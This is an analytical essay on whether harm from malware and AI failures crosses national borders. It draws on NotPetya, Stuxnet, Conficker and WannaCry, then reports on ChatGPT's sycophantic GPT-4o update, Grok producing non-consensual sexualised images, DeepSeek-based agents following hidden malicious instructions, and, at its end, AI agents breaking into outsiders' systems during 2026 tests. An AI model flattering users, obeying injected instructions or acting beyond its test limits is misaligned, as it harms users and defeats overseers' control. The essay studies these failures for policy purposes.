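The attack hit people wherever the service had customers, as a bad software update would. If "several thousand" customers in Ukraine means 5,000 and "tens of thousands" elsewhere means 30,000, six out of seven affected customers were outside Ukraine. An accidental fault in the same part of the network could have cut off the same people. Viasat, an American company, owned the network, and a subsidiary of the French company Eutelsat ran the affected part, so even the service's home country would be hard to name.

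The network's division into sections limited the damage. The attack stayed within one section for consumer broadband, and most KA-SAT users kept their connections whichever country they were in.

Counting affected customers overstates how much of this outage's harm fell outside Ukraine, whereas for NotPetya it understates it. Most of the customers were outside Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the outage had caused a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. A German household without internet for a few days suffers much less than a country that loses communications during an invasion.

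### Customers who never had the malware

A company can also lose money when its supplier stops working. When NotPetya shut down Maersk's systems, several of its terminals around the world could not operate and customers could not book shipments or get prices, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact*. The attack also left Merck unable to supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

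Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure this harm. They used a database of almost a million trading relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies in the table. They then took annual accounts for 2014 to 2018 from a set of 15,781 companies and compared each affected customer with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. One of their examples has two American makers of medical equipment. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. The estimated effect is:

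(change in profitability of affected customers) − (change in profitability of similar companies)

Profitability here means operating profit divided by total assets. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that hit the whole industry in that country, such as a fall in demand. This works only if the two groups' profitability would otherwise have moved together. Their profits did follow similar paths before 2017.

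After the attack, affected customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points more than that of similar companies, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. The 1.3-point difference is about a quarter of the profitability of a typical company in the sample. Crosignani and colleagues found no clear effect on the hit companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

The loss also depended on how easily a customer could buy elsewhere. Customers with one to four suppliers in the hit company's industry lost 2.9 points, and those with five or more had no measurable loss. Affected customers borrowed more and spent their cash reserves, but they did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had added 13% to 15% more new suppliers in that industry than comparable companies had.

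Gofman (2020), a finance researcher who discussed the paper at a conference, distinguished lost sales from the possibility that the computer trouble itself spread between trading partners. The accounts cannot fully rule out such spread, since NotPetya did sometimes pass between business partners. But an infection would also have hurt customers with many suppliers, so the pattern fits missed deliveries better. Some of the comparison companies may also have taken business from the affected ones, in which case the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the loss to the world as a whole.

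Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the companies hit directly lost. This estimate is much weaker than the finding that profitability fell. It can be reproduced from their published averages by assuming that customers lost 1.3% of their annual *profits*. But the comparison found a loss equal to 1.3% of *assets*, which for the same companies would be about $118 billion a year. That is not believable for an outage that cost its direct victims $1.8 billion. The comparison gives small and large companies equal weight, while the largest quarter of the customers hold about 80% of the assets. Smaller companies may have driven the average, so it cannot simply be applied to the largest ones. Adding $7.3 billion to $1.8 billion also does not confirm the popular $10 billion figure, which probably has a different basis.

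The paper does not divide the losses by country, so it gives no value for *s*, but it shows that the harm crossed borders. About 98 of the customers were American, and the fall in profits still appears when only US companies are included.

China avoided most of the CrowdStrike outage by using other software, but using different software does not protect a country from missed deliveries. If a misbehaving AI system stopped production at Chinese factories, American companies that relied on them would lose money even if nobody in the United States used the system. Evidence from the 2017 NotPetya attack suggests that such losses would fall mostly on direct customers with few alternative suppliers. However, NotPetya stopped a small number of large companies for a few weeks, while the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend. A failure that closed most of an industry at once would leave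 customers with nobody else to buy from, so its effects could spread further along the supply chain.

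## What has kept harmful software within limits

NotPetya did most of its financial damage outside the country it targeted, but several other destructive programs harmed only one country, or even one site. These programs are the best evidence for the assumption that harm stays local, because they ran on ordinary computers and networks and the harm was still narrow. These cases show that limits can work, but in most of them the harm fell outside the country that built the program. Whether a limit would keep the harm from an accident inside that country depends on where the limit came from.

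### A payload that waits for one target

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in mid-2010, infected machines in more than 155 countries and probably damaged equipment at one plant. The security site Lawfare attributes the worm to the United States and Israel. The likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to spread through USB sticks and local networks until somebody carried it inside.

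Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* describes the checks Stuxnet made before doing any damage. It looked for computers with Siemens software for programming industrial controllers. It then checked that the controller was a particular model with a particular communications card, and that the system had at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either or both of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and the other in Finland. It monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It changed their speed only after these checks, first raising it to as much as 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then, about four weeks later, lowering it towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes.

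On an ordinary infected PC, the payload did nothing, as the security writer Bruce Schneier explained on Schneier on Security.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed there. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that the frequencies in Stuxnet's code closely fit this type of centrifuge, which normally runs at about 1,064 hertz and whose rotor would probably fly apart at 1,410. But they could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted, and Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway. They call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but leave the question open.

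By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 machines infected with Stuxnet, about 60% of them in Iran. The other 40,000 or so were in countries that the worm's creators had no apparent reason to attack. The American oil company Chevron found the worm in its systems but apparently suffered no damage. According to Computer Weekly, a Chevron manager told the Wall Street Journal that the US government probably had not realised how far the worm had spread.

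Stuxnet's developers also tried to limit its spread, with much less success. The worm spread only over local networks and removable drives, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three machines. It stopped infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. Symantec nevertheless traced 12,000 infections, across 1,800 network domains, back to ten initial infections at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. Symantec thinks the worm got out through those organisations' business partners.

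The payload check worked because the developers could describe the target exactly, down to the make of its converters, but they could not control where people would carry a USB stick.

Stuxnet therefore shows that a program can spread very widely and do almost all its damage in one place, but not that the damage stays in the country of origin. If Americans and Israelis built it, the known loss in the United States was the cost of removing it from some office computers, while Iran probably lost the centrifuges, so the spillover ratio *s* for Iran would be enormous.

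### Checks on language, keyboard and time zone

Many criminals write programs that avoid certain countries. WeLiveSecurity's *Malware trying to avoid some countries* (2009) describes one that exits if the computer's default language is Russian. It also describes a similar check in the first version of Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. That version did not install itself if the user had installed a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

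Conficker's first version, Conficker A, also looked up the location of each address before attacking it and skipped those in Ukraine. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, found that the next version, Conficker B, dropped both checks, which makes it possible to estimate how well the checks worked. Every day, infected machines tried to contact a new list of web addresses for instructions. Porras and colleagues worked out the lists in advance, registered some of the addresses and counted the machines that contacted them.

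| Country | Conficker A | Conficker B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 35,422 | 255,889 | 7.2 |
| Russia | 229,497 | 718,883 | 3.1 |
| Romania | 38,497 | 153,666 | 4.0 |
| Moldova | 700 | 15,563 | 22 |
| Belarus | 43 | 1,356 | 32 |
| World | 4,743,658 | 6,767,602 | 1.4 |

These figures are counts of internet addresses, so they overstate the number of infected machines. Porras and colleagues estimated under one million active infections for A and under three million for B.

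The checks may have kept out about half of the infections that Conficker A would otherwise have caused in Ukraine. Ukraine's count rose sevenfold with Conficker B, which lacked the checks, while the world's rose by less than half. But the count also rose three- or fourfold in Russia and Romania, whose addresses Conficker A did not skip. The estimate of half assumes that Ukraine's would have risen by as much anyway, which is uncertain because the increase was far larger in Moldova and Belarus. Conficker B had extra ways to spread, including USB sticks and a list of common passwords, and these may have suited some countries more than others.

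At least some of the 35,422 Ukrainian addresses probably belonged to machines that the checks should have protected. Keyboard layout is also a poor sign of location. A check based on it would have treated a computer in Kyiv with only Russian and English layouts as foreign, and spared one in Toronto with a Ukrainian layout.

Porras and colleagues suggest that Conficker's authors may have wanted to avoid police attention at home. They also recorded a suspicious connection from Kyiv that may have come from the authors' own tests, although they note that some of the clues could be a deliberate diversion. If Conficker did come from Ukraine, sparing the home country made the harm less local, since *s* for China was about 36 for version A, compared with about 6 for version B.

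In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP, whose attacks on shared code had already reached the European Commission, released a program that destroyed data only on machines that appeared to be Iranian. According to the security company Aikido, the program checked whether a machine was set to Tehran's time zone or used Iranian Persian as its system language. If either was true, it erased the machine, or the whole cluster if the machine belonged to a group of servers managed together. Elsewhere, it installed a backdoor on clusters and did nothing to single machines.

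The code is good evidence of what the group intended, but little is known about its effects. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, told Krebs on Security (2026) that the program was active only briefly and that nobody could reliably tell whether it had destroyed anything. Eriksen thought the Iranian theme might have been an attempt to get attention.

The check would also have misidentified some servers. Many administrators set their servers to universal time regardless of location, so a server in Iran with that setting and English as its language would have survived, while an Iranian company's server in Frankfurt might not have. Protection for everyone else depended on a single line of code in a program its authors were changing quickly.

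### Attacks that people place by hand

In some of the narrowest attacks, people broke into a chosen network and installed the destructive program themselves. In August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It could copy itself across the company's internal network, but it could not search the internet for new victims. Industroyer, which cut off part of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour in December 2016, was narrower still, because its operators had to configure it for the target substation's equipment.

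On 23 February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers used a program called HermeticWiper to destroy data at several Ukrainian organisations. A companion program could spread it, but only inside a local network. The recorded spillover was small, mainly machines in Latvia and Lithuania that belonged to contractors of the Ukrainian government.

Attackers who can already choose where a program runs have little reason to make it spread, and a program that spreads is more likely to expose them. But the harm can still reach people in other countries who depend on the targeted machines, as the 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network showed.

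Shamoon is the most useful of these examples for understanding accidents. This destructive program ran on tens of thousands of machines at a company that operates worldwide, yet it stayed in the company's network, mainly because it had no code for spreading further.

### The leaked exploit behind WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, without targeting particular victims or checking where the computer was. The White House later said it had locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

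The exploit that spread WannaCry, known as EternalBlue, was a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for its own use from a flaw in Windows. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). After learning of the theft, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. By the end of April, other criminals were already using it to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers.

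WannaCry used a modified version. In December, the United States blamed North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiracy. The charges, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, also cover the attack on Sony Pictures and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

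As long as only the NSA had the Windows exploit EternalBlue, the agency's choice of targets limited the harm it could do. Nothing in the code enforced that choice, so the limit vanished when the code leaked. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compares the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison understates the problem, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be reused and copied. The NotPetya malware used EternalBlue six weeks after Microsoft's piece was published.

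WannaCry has no clear country of origin. Americans built the part that let it spread, and North Koreans apparently built the rest. Whichever country is counted as the origin, most of the harm occurred outside it.

### How a kill switch stopped the damage

Before encrypting anything, each new copy of WannaCry tried to open a web address of random-looking letters. The copy stopped if a site answered, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and spread, as Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* explains. Nobody owned the address until a researcher known as MalwareTech, at the security company Kryptos Logic, noticed it in the code and registered it on the day of the outbreak. Registration cost $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*.

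Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before a researcher registered its kill-switch domain, and that it then reached another 2 to 3 million without damaging them. If the first group was 300,000, the kill switch prevented damage to about nine out of ten of the machines the worm reached. The estimate is rough because Kryptos Logic saw about 727,000 IP addresses in two weeks and had to judge how many machines were behind each one.

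WannaCry's creators probably never meant to include a kill switch. The worm checked whether an unregistered web address responded, which Kryptos Logic presumes was a failed attempt to avoid study. Researchers often run malware on an isolated computer that answers every web request, so a response from an address nobody owns suggests that the malware is on a test machine. Registering the address made the worm treat every computer that could reach it as a test machine and shut down.

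WannaCry stopped only if it got an answer from a particular web address, so any machine that couldn't reach the address was in danger. Kryptos Logic warned that some internet providers may have blocked the address because they took it for a sign of infection, which would have exposed their customers. A reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site that tracks attacks, described a provider that disconnected a line because it had been used to look up the address. Filters inside company networks could also have blocked it. Attackers tried to knock the address offline by flooding it with traffic, some of it from devices infected with the Mirai malware. If they had succeeded during the first two days, the worm could have resumed its damage everywhere.

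A kill switch would be safer if the program needed a regular signal to keep running, rather than a signal to stop, because the program would then stop whenever it lost contact. However, a network fault could also shut down every copy that was working properly.

The switch did not remove the worm or repair the flaw. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million attempts that the switch had stopped, and at least 100 million more were arriving every month. Over 24 hours in a later year, 220,648 IP addresses in 184 countries were still contacting the switch. Anyone could have edited the code to remove the check. Copies with different kill-switch addresses appeared within days, but they hardly spread, partly because researchers quickly registered those addresses too.

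### National filters and separate software

A country that could block a worm at its border would, in theory, gain a lot of time. If a perfect filter closed the border in both directions after one infection got in, a randomly searching worm's infections inside the country would at first grow at the rate *hK* instead of *K*, where *h* is the country's share of the world's vulnerable machines.

China had about 5% of the machines that Code Red infected in 2001. If a filter had blocked the worm at China's border, infections inside the country would have doubled about every 7.5 hours instead of every 23 minutes. The worm would have needed more than four days to infect the 18,141 Chinese machines that it infected in less than 14 hours. The faster Slammer worm would have finished spreading there in about 20 minutes even with the filter. A worm that prefers nearby addresses would be slowed less,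 because fewer of its attempts would be blocked at the border.

In practice, national internet filters have not kept worms out. China has one of the most extensive filtering systems, but it had about 2.6 million Conficker addresses, a quarter of the total and more than any other country. The United States had about 192,000. China was also the worst affected country in Kryptos Logic's data on WannaCry. The Chinese system mainly blocks websites and services that the government objects to, while these worms spread through direct connections between Windows machines. Conficker B could also cross the border on a USB stick.

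Both research teams suspect that pirated copies of Windows made the problem worse, because their owners often did not install updates. Filtering may therefore still have prevented some infections in China, but the figures show that a country can filter its internet heavily and suffer more than most.

Separate software has a better record, but it protects a country only from faults in the products it avoids. China had low exposure to the CrowdStrike fault for this reason. It had no such protection from WannaCry, because its offices and homes were full of Windows computers.

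Stuxnet's low infection count in China is weak evidence of another success for China. *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 3*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, counted more than 5,000 infections each in Iran, India and Indonesia over four days, but only five in China. Securelist also warned that such counts cover only countries where a company has customers. Even if the Chinese figure is right, it may be low because few people carried USB sticks between Iranian and Chinese companies.

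Filtering can also hide an outbreak from the people trying to measure it. In August 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new Stuxnet infections in Iran. It concluded that Iran had probably blocked connections to the worm's control servers and that the infections were continuing. The block would have kept the attackers from sending new instructions to infected machines, but it also cut off the data Symantec was using to help warn victims.

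### Whether an accident would have any limits

Apart from the national barriers, attackers created nearly all of these limits to serve their own aims. Stuxnet's creators probably wanted to stay hidden, and Conficker's may have wanted to avoid prison. The people behind Shamoon and Industroyer had particular victims in mind. An AI developer cannot program a system to check that it has reached the right target if the system was never meant to have a target.

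Some limits work even if nobody foresees the failure. Stuxnet's stop date would have worked whatever the worm was doing, and so would making a program stop unless it receives a signal to continue. Developers can build both limits into an AI system and can also restrict which networks it may contact. But they have to do so before an accident, accept the inconvenience, and make sure that a fault in the system does not also disable the limits. Stuxnet's developers were skilled and had every reason to be careful, yet the worm still escaped from the organisations where they released it. WannaCry's kill switch worked only because an outsider happened to notice it within hours.

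Software that does harm by accident also isn't designed to spread. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, and it used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. A payroll program with a bug does not search the internet for vulnerable machines, guess their passwords and install itself. Most faulty software does its damage on the computers where people put it, as Shamoon did even though it had no limit on location. For ordinary faults, this is a stronger reason to expect harm to stay local than any of the deliberate limits, because it does not depend on anyone's foresight.

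However, people may install a program on computers all over the world, as CrowdStrike's customers did, so the harm doesn't have to start in the country that built the program.

The reply also assumes that a failing system cannot acquire a way to spread. WannaCry spread around the world through a flaw that its creators did not have to discover, because a working exploit was already online. An ordinary program with a bug cannot search for such an exploit, but the reply is much weaker for a system that can find, understand and run published exploits.

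## Where AI systems are used, and where their faults are felt

CrowdStrike's customers had installed its program, but most people who use AI install very little. They open a website or an app, and the AI runs on the developer's computers. A fault in such a service can harm people in a hundred countries without spreading, because it already has users there.

### How many of the users are abroad

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimates nearly 90% of its users are outside the United States and Canada. The true figure may be slightly lower. India had 100 million of about 800 million weekly users in early 2026 and still ranked behind the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M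 Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*. Americans therefore made up more than 12.5% of users, which leaves less than 87.5% for everyone else.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a larger American share. The United States accounted for 21.6% of its use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, and Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use came from abroad. Anthropic found that India was second, with 5.8% in November 2025. If harm followed use, the spillover ratio *s* for India would be about 0.27.

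Revenue is distributed differently from use. Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock-market filing. The last column of the table shows what *s* would be for all other countries combined if harm followed each measure.

| Measure | United States | All other countries | Combined *s* |
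|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, early 2026 | about 12% | about 88% | about 7 |
| Use of Claude's consumer service, 2025 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 3.6 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | about 67% | about 33% | 0.5 |

A fault that upset or misled individual users would therefore do most of its harm abroad, while one that stopped work at paying businesses might do most of it at home. The revenue figure is a rough guide, because about 47% of Anthropic's sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, whose customers may be in other countries.

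According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used a generative AI product, from any developer, in the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the United States was 33.0%, which ranked 21st. The United States builds most of the leading systems but has roughly 4% of the world's working-age people, so only about 7% of all AI users would be American.

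However, American and Chinese services have largely separate users. OpenAI does not operate in China, where China's DeepSeek had 89% of the market in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Few people in North America or Europe used DeepSeek. This separation protects each country from faults in the other's services, as a similar separation protected China from CrowdStrike's. But many people in India, Brazil and most of Africa can use both American and Chinese services.

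### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's model weights stay on servers that OpenAI controls, which process every message and send back the reply. When OpenAI loads a new version onto those servers, users in every country get it without downloading anything, and they cannot postpone it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then scores answers the model writes itself and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

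For this update, OpenAI combined several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

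The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The faulty model was therefore live for about five days, and OpenAI made its first correction after more than three.

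ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 88% of them lived outside the United States, up to 440 million people abroad could have encountered the fault. Not all of them would have opened ChatGPT in those five days, and many who did would have asked about recipes or homework. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to users' mental health but did not estimate how many people were harmed, so the case is strong evidence that a fault can spread widely but only weak evidence of how much harm it does.

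Flattery is harder to notice than the crashes that alerted CrowdStrike, and users' ratings helped hide it. Once OpenAI acted, it could remove the fault in every country without anyone having to repair a machine by hand.

Some faults would outlast such a rollback. Anthropic (2026) found that about a third of conversations on Claude's consumer service, and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, involve computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding. If a model wrote the same security flaw into its users' programs for five days, restoring the old model would not remove the flaw from those programs, and their customers could be in any country.

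### Images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American company founded by Elon Musk, and people can use it inside Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. They could do this in a reply to the person's own post, where everyone could see the result.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, using a different definition, estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

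The people in the pictures lived in many countries, and they did not have to use Grok to be harmed by it. A musician in Rio de Janeiro told Reuters that users had turned her New Year's Eve photograph into nearly naked images of her. Other people pictured included Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, the British journalist Samantha Smith and the American writer Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI.

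A person asked for each of these images, so this is largely a case of misuse, but Grok also failed to refuse. Reuters reporters tested it in January, after X had announced new limits, by uploading photographs of themselves and one another and stating that the people shown did not consent. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 attempts in a later round. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI could evidently have built a system that refused them too.

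People chose the victims, as in the SolarWinds attack, so the victims' countries are poor evidence of where an accident would cause harm. Grok's failure to refuse is better evidence, because its weak limits were the same in every country where it was available, at about the same time.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within a week. But the Guardian reported that people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still use Grok through X, which neither government had blocked. They could also reach Grok's own website with a VPN, which can make a user's traffic appear to come from another country.

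Even a perfect block would have stopped only people in Malaysia from making such images. Someone in Texas could still have altered a Malaysian woman's photograph and published it worldwide. To protect her, Malaysia needed xAI to change the product everywhere.

On 9 January X limited image requests on the site to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothes. All three governments had lifted their blocks by early February, after receiving promises of better safeguards. The blocks may have helped put pressure on X, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the investigations that regulators in Britain, the European Union and California also opened in January.

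### Systems that serve one place

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score. The model learned from past cases, and not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score. A civil servant checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high.

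The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of benefits. Families lost their homes and went into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm. Dutch law, as officials then applied it, could make a family repay everything because of a small mistake, and officials pursued many families for reasons unrelated to the model's scores.

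Almost all of the harm stayed in the Netherlands because the model had one user, which applied it only to Dutch benefit claims. The harm still fell heavily on residents with foreign nationality or foreign parents, so harm can stay inside a country without falling mainly on its citizens.

The way the authority used the model limited where it could do harm. If a company had sold the same model to tax authorities in ten countries, the model could have harmed families in all of them. That harm would still have been easier to trace than harm from a chatbot, because each authority would have kept a record of the people it scored.

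Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in several American cities. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her.

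A physical machine can injure only the people near it, so the injury was confined to one street. But the same faulty software ran in the rest of Cruise's fleet, across several cities, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to correct it. Cruise had also announced plans for services in Dubai and Tokyo. If those services had been running the same version, the fault would have been present on two continents, although it would have hurt someone there only after a similar accident.

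A chatbot has none of these limits. It can serve many customers, work without a car at the scene, and take questions from people who aren't in any national database. A developer may sell the same model for both kinds of use, so where the harm occurs can depend more on the product than on the model.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it controlled every copy. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once other people download it. They retrain their copies for new tasks and build products on them, and a fault in the original can pass into all the retrained models and products.

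DeepSeek published the weights of its main model under a licence that lets anyone change and resell it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. The center belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but anyone who downloads the model would also get the weakness the center described.

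A developer can have little time to find such faults before it makes a model's weights public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Chinese model, led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December 2026, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could have corrected a fault much as OpenAI did. Since then it has been able to publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

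Moonshot did take one precaution that applies in every country where somebody runs the model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only a small part of the new ability. It also addresses misuse more than accidents.

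Open weights also weaken the separation between American and Chinese users. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the American company relied heavily on models from the Chinese company Alibaba for its customer-service agent. An American who has never used a Chinese chatbot can therefore encounter a fault in a Chinese model through an American business.

This kind of spread has some advantages over a central service. A developer cannot change downloaded copies by mistake, so open weights could not have an equivalent of the GPT-4o update, which spread a fault to hundreds of millions of people within two days. Users can also repair their own copies without waiting for the developer. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, many people use them through hosting companies, which can replace a faulty version for all their customers. But each company has to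 learn of the fault and decide to act, and some copies will belong to people who never hear of it.

### Who pays when the developer is in another country

A person harmed by a foreign AI system has to find a court that will hear the case. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but a court would have had to decide whether it had authority over the case, which country's law applied and whether OpenAI was responsible for what the chatbot wrote. The case was simple compared with other AI accidents, because it had one victim and one identifiable developer.

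Open-weight models add another company to the dispute. Suppose a business in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama, and the chatbot gives patients false health information. Tran argues that the local business's liability would be relatively clear, but that Meta's is unsettled. The patients could then have a good claim against a local business that is too small to pay them, while their claim against Meta, which could pay, would be uncertain.

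Tran compares this with nuclear power, where governments agreed on rules before most of the major accidents. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, a reactor's operator is liable even if nobody proves it was at fault. Victims sue the operator in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris system now requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. This is well below the $4.9 billion in losses that Johansmeyer traced to NotPetya.

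Those rules are written for accidents with one operator and one location. An AI developer may train a model in one country and run it in a second for users in a third, and other companies may alter the model before it reaches those users. Tran doubts that governments could easily choose which of these companies should be liable, since many companies that deploy AI are small.

A treaty also protects only the countries that join it. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a country under the Paris Convention did not automatically create liability for damage in a country under the Vienna Convention, and China's operators were outside both. Tran expects the rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement on AI even harder, because each government has a reason to let foreigners bear the costs of its own industry.

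Compensation could change the incentive to race as well as help victims. In the two-country game, suppose that the country whose system misbehaves has to pay a share *c* of the other country's loss. The gain from racing against a racing rival becomes:

(*V* + *K*)/2 − *pL*(1 − *s* + 2*cs*)/2

The 2 appears because each payment adds to the builder's loss and reduces the other country's loss by the same amount. With the earlier numbers and fully shared harm, the gain is 8 − 20*c*. If no court will hear the claim, *c* is 0 and the country gains 8 by racing. The gain falls to zero when *c* is 0.4, and with full compensation the country would lose 12. Partial liability could therefore stop a race, but only if the builder expected to pay after a disaster, when it might be unable or unwilling to do so.

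### Keeping a service out of some countries

A developer can also limit its reach in advance by refusing to serve a country. OpenAI does not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, so people there had no official access to the GPT-4o update. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

American developers adopted most of these restrictions to satisfy sanctions or to keep powerful systems away from rivals. As a side effect, the restrictions protect those rivals from accidents, while friendly countries that use the services remain exposed.

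People who lose access to one country's AI often turn to another's. Microsoft estimated that China's DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in 2025. Its users there were exposed to faults in Chinese AI instead of some of the faults in American AI.

Restrictions are weaker still for open-weight models. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give individuals or companies based in the European Union the right to use the model. Meta has grounds to object if they use it anyway, but the files will still work there. The licence also allows Europeans to use products that companies elsewhere have built on the model.

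Nor can a developer's list of countries prevent losses that pass through trade, as some of NotPetya's did.

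## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

An AI agent with internet access can reach computers in a country even if its developer refuses to serve customers there. In 2026, agents from four American developers got into outsiders' systems during tests, and a Chinese model went online during a test without breaking into anything. The agents got online because the software around them had flaws, because somebody had left a connection open by mistake, or because the testers had allowed it.

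These cases are more direct evidence than computer worms about whether harm from a misbehaving AI system would stay inside the country that built it, because no person picked the targets and the developers did not intend the harm. Their main weakness is that most of the developers have not disclosed where the affected organisations were.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

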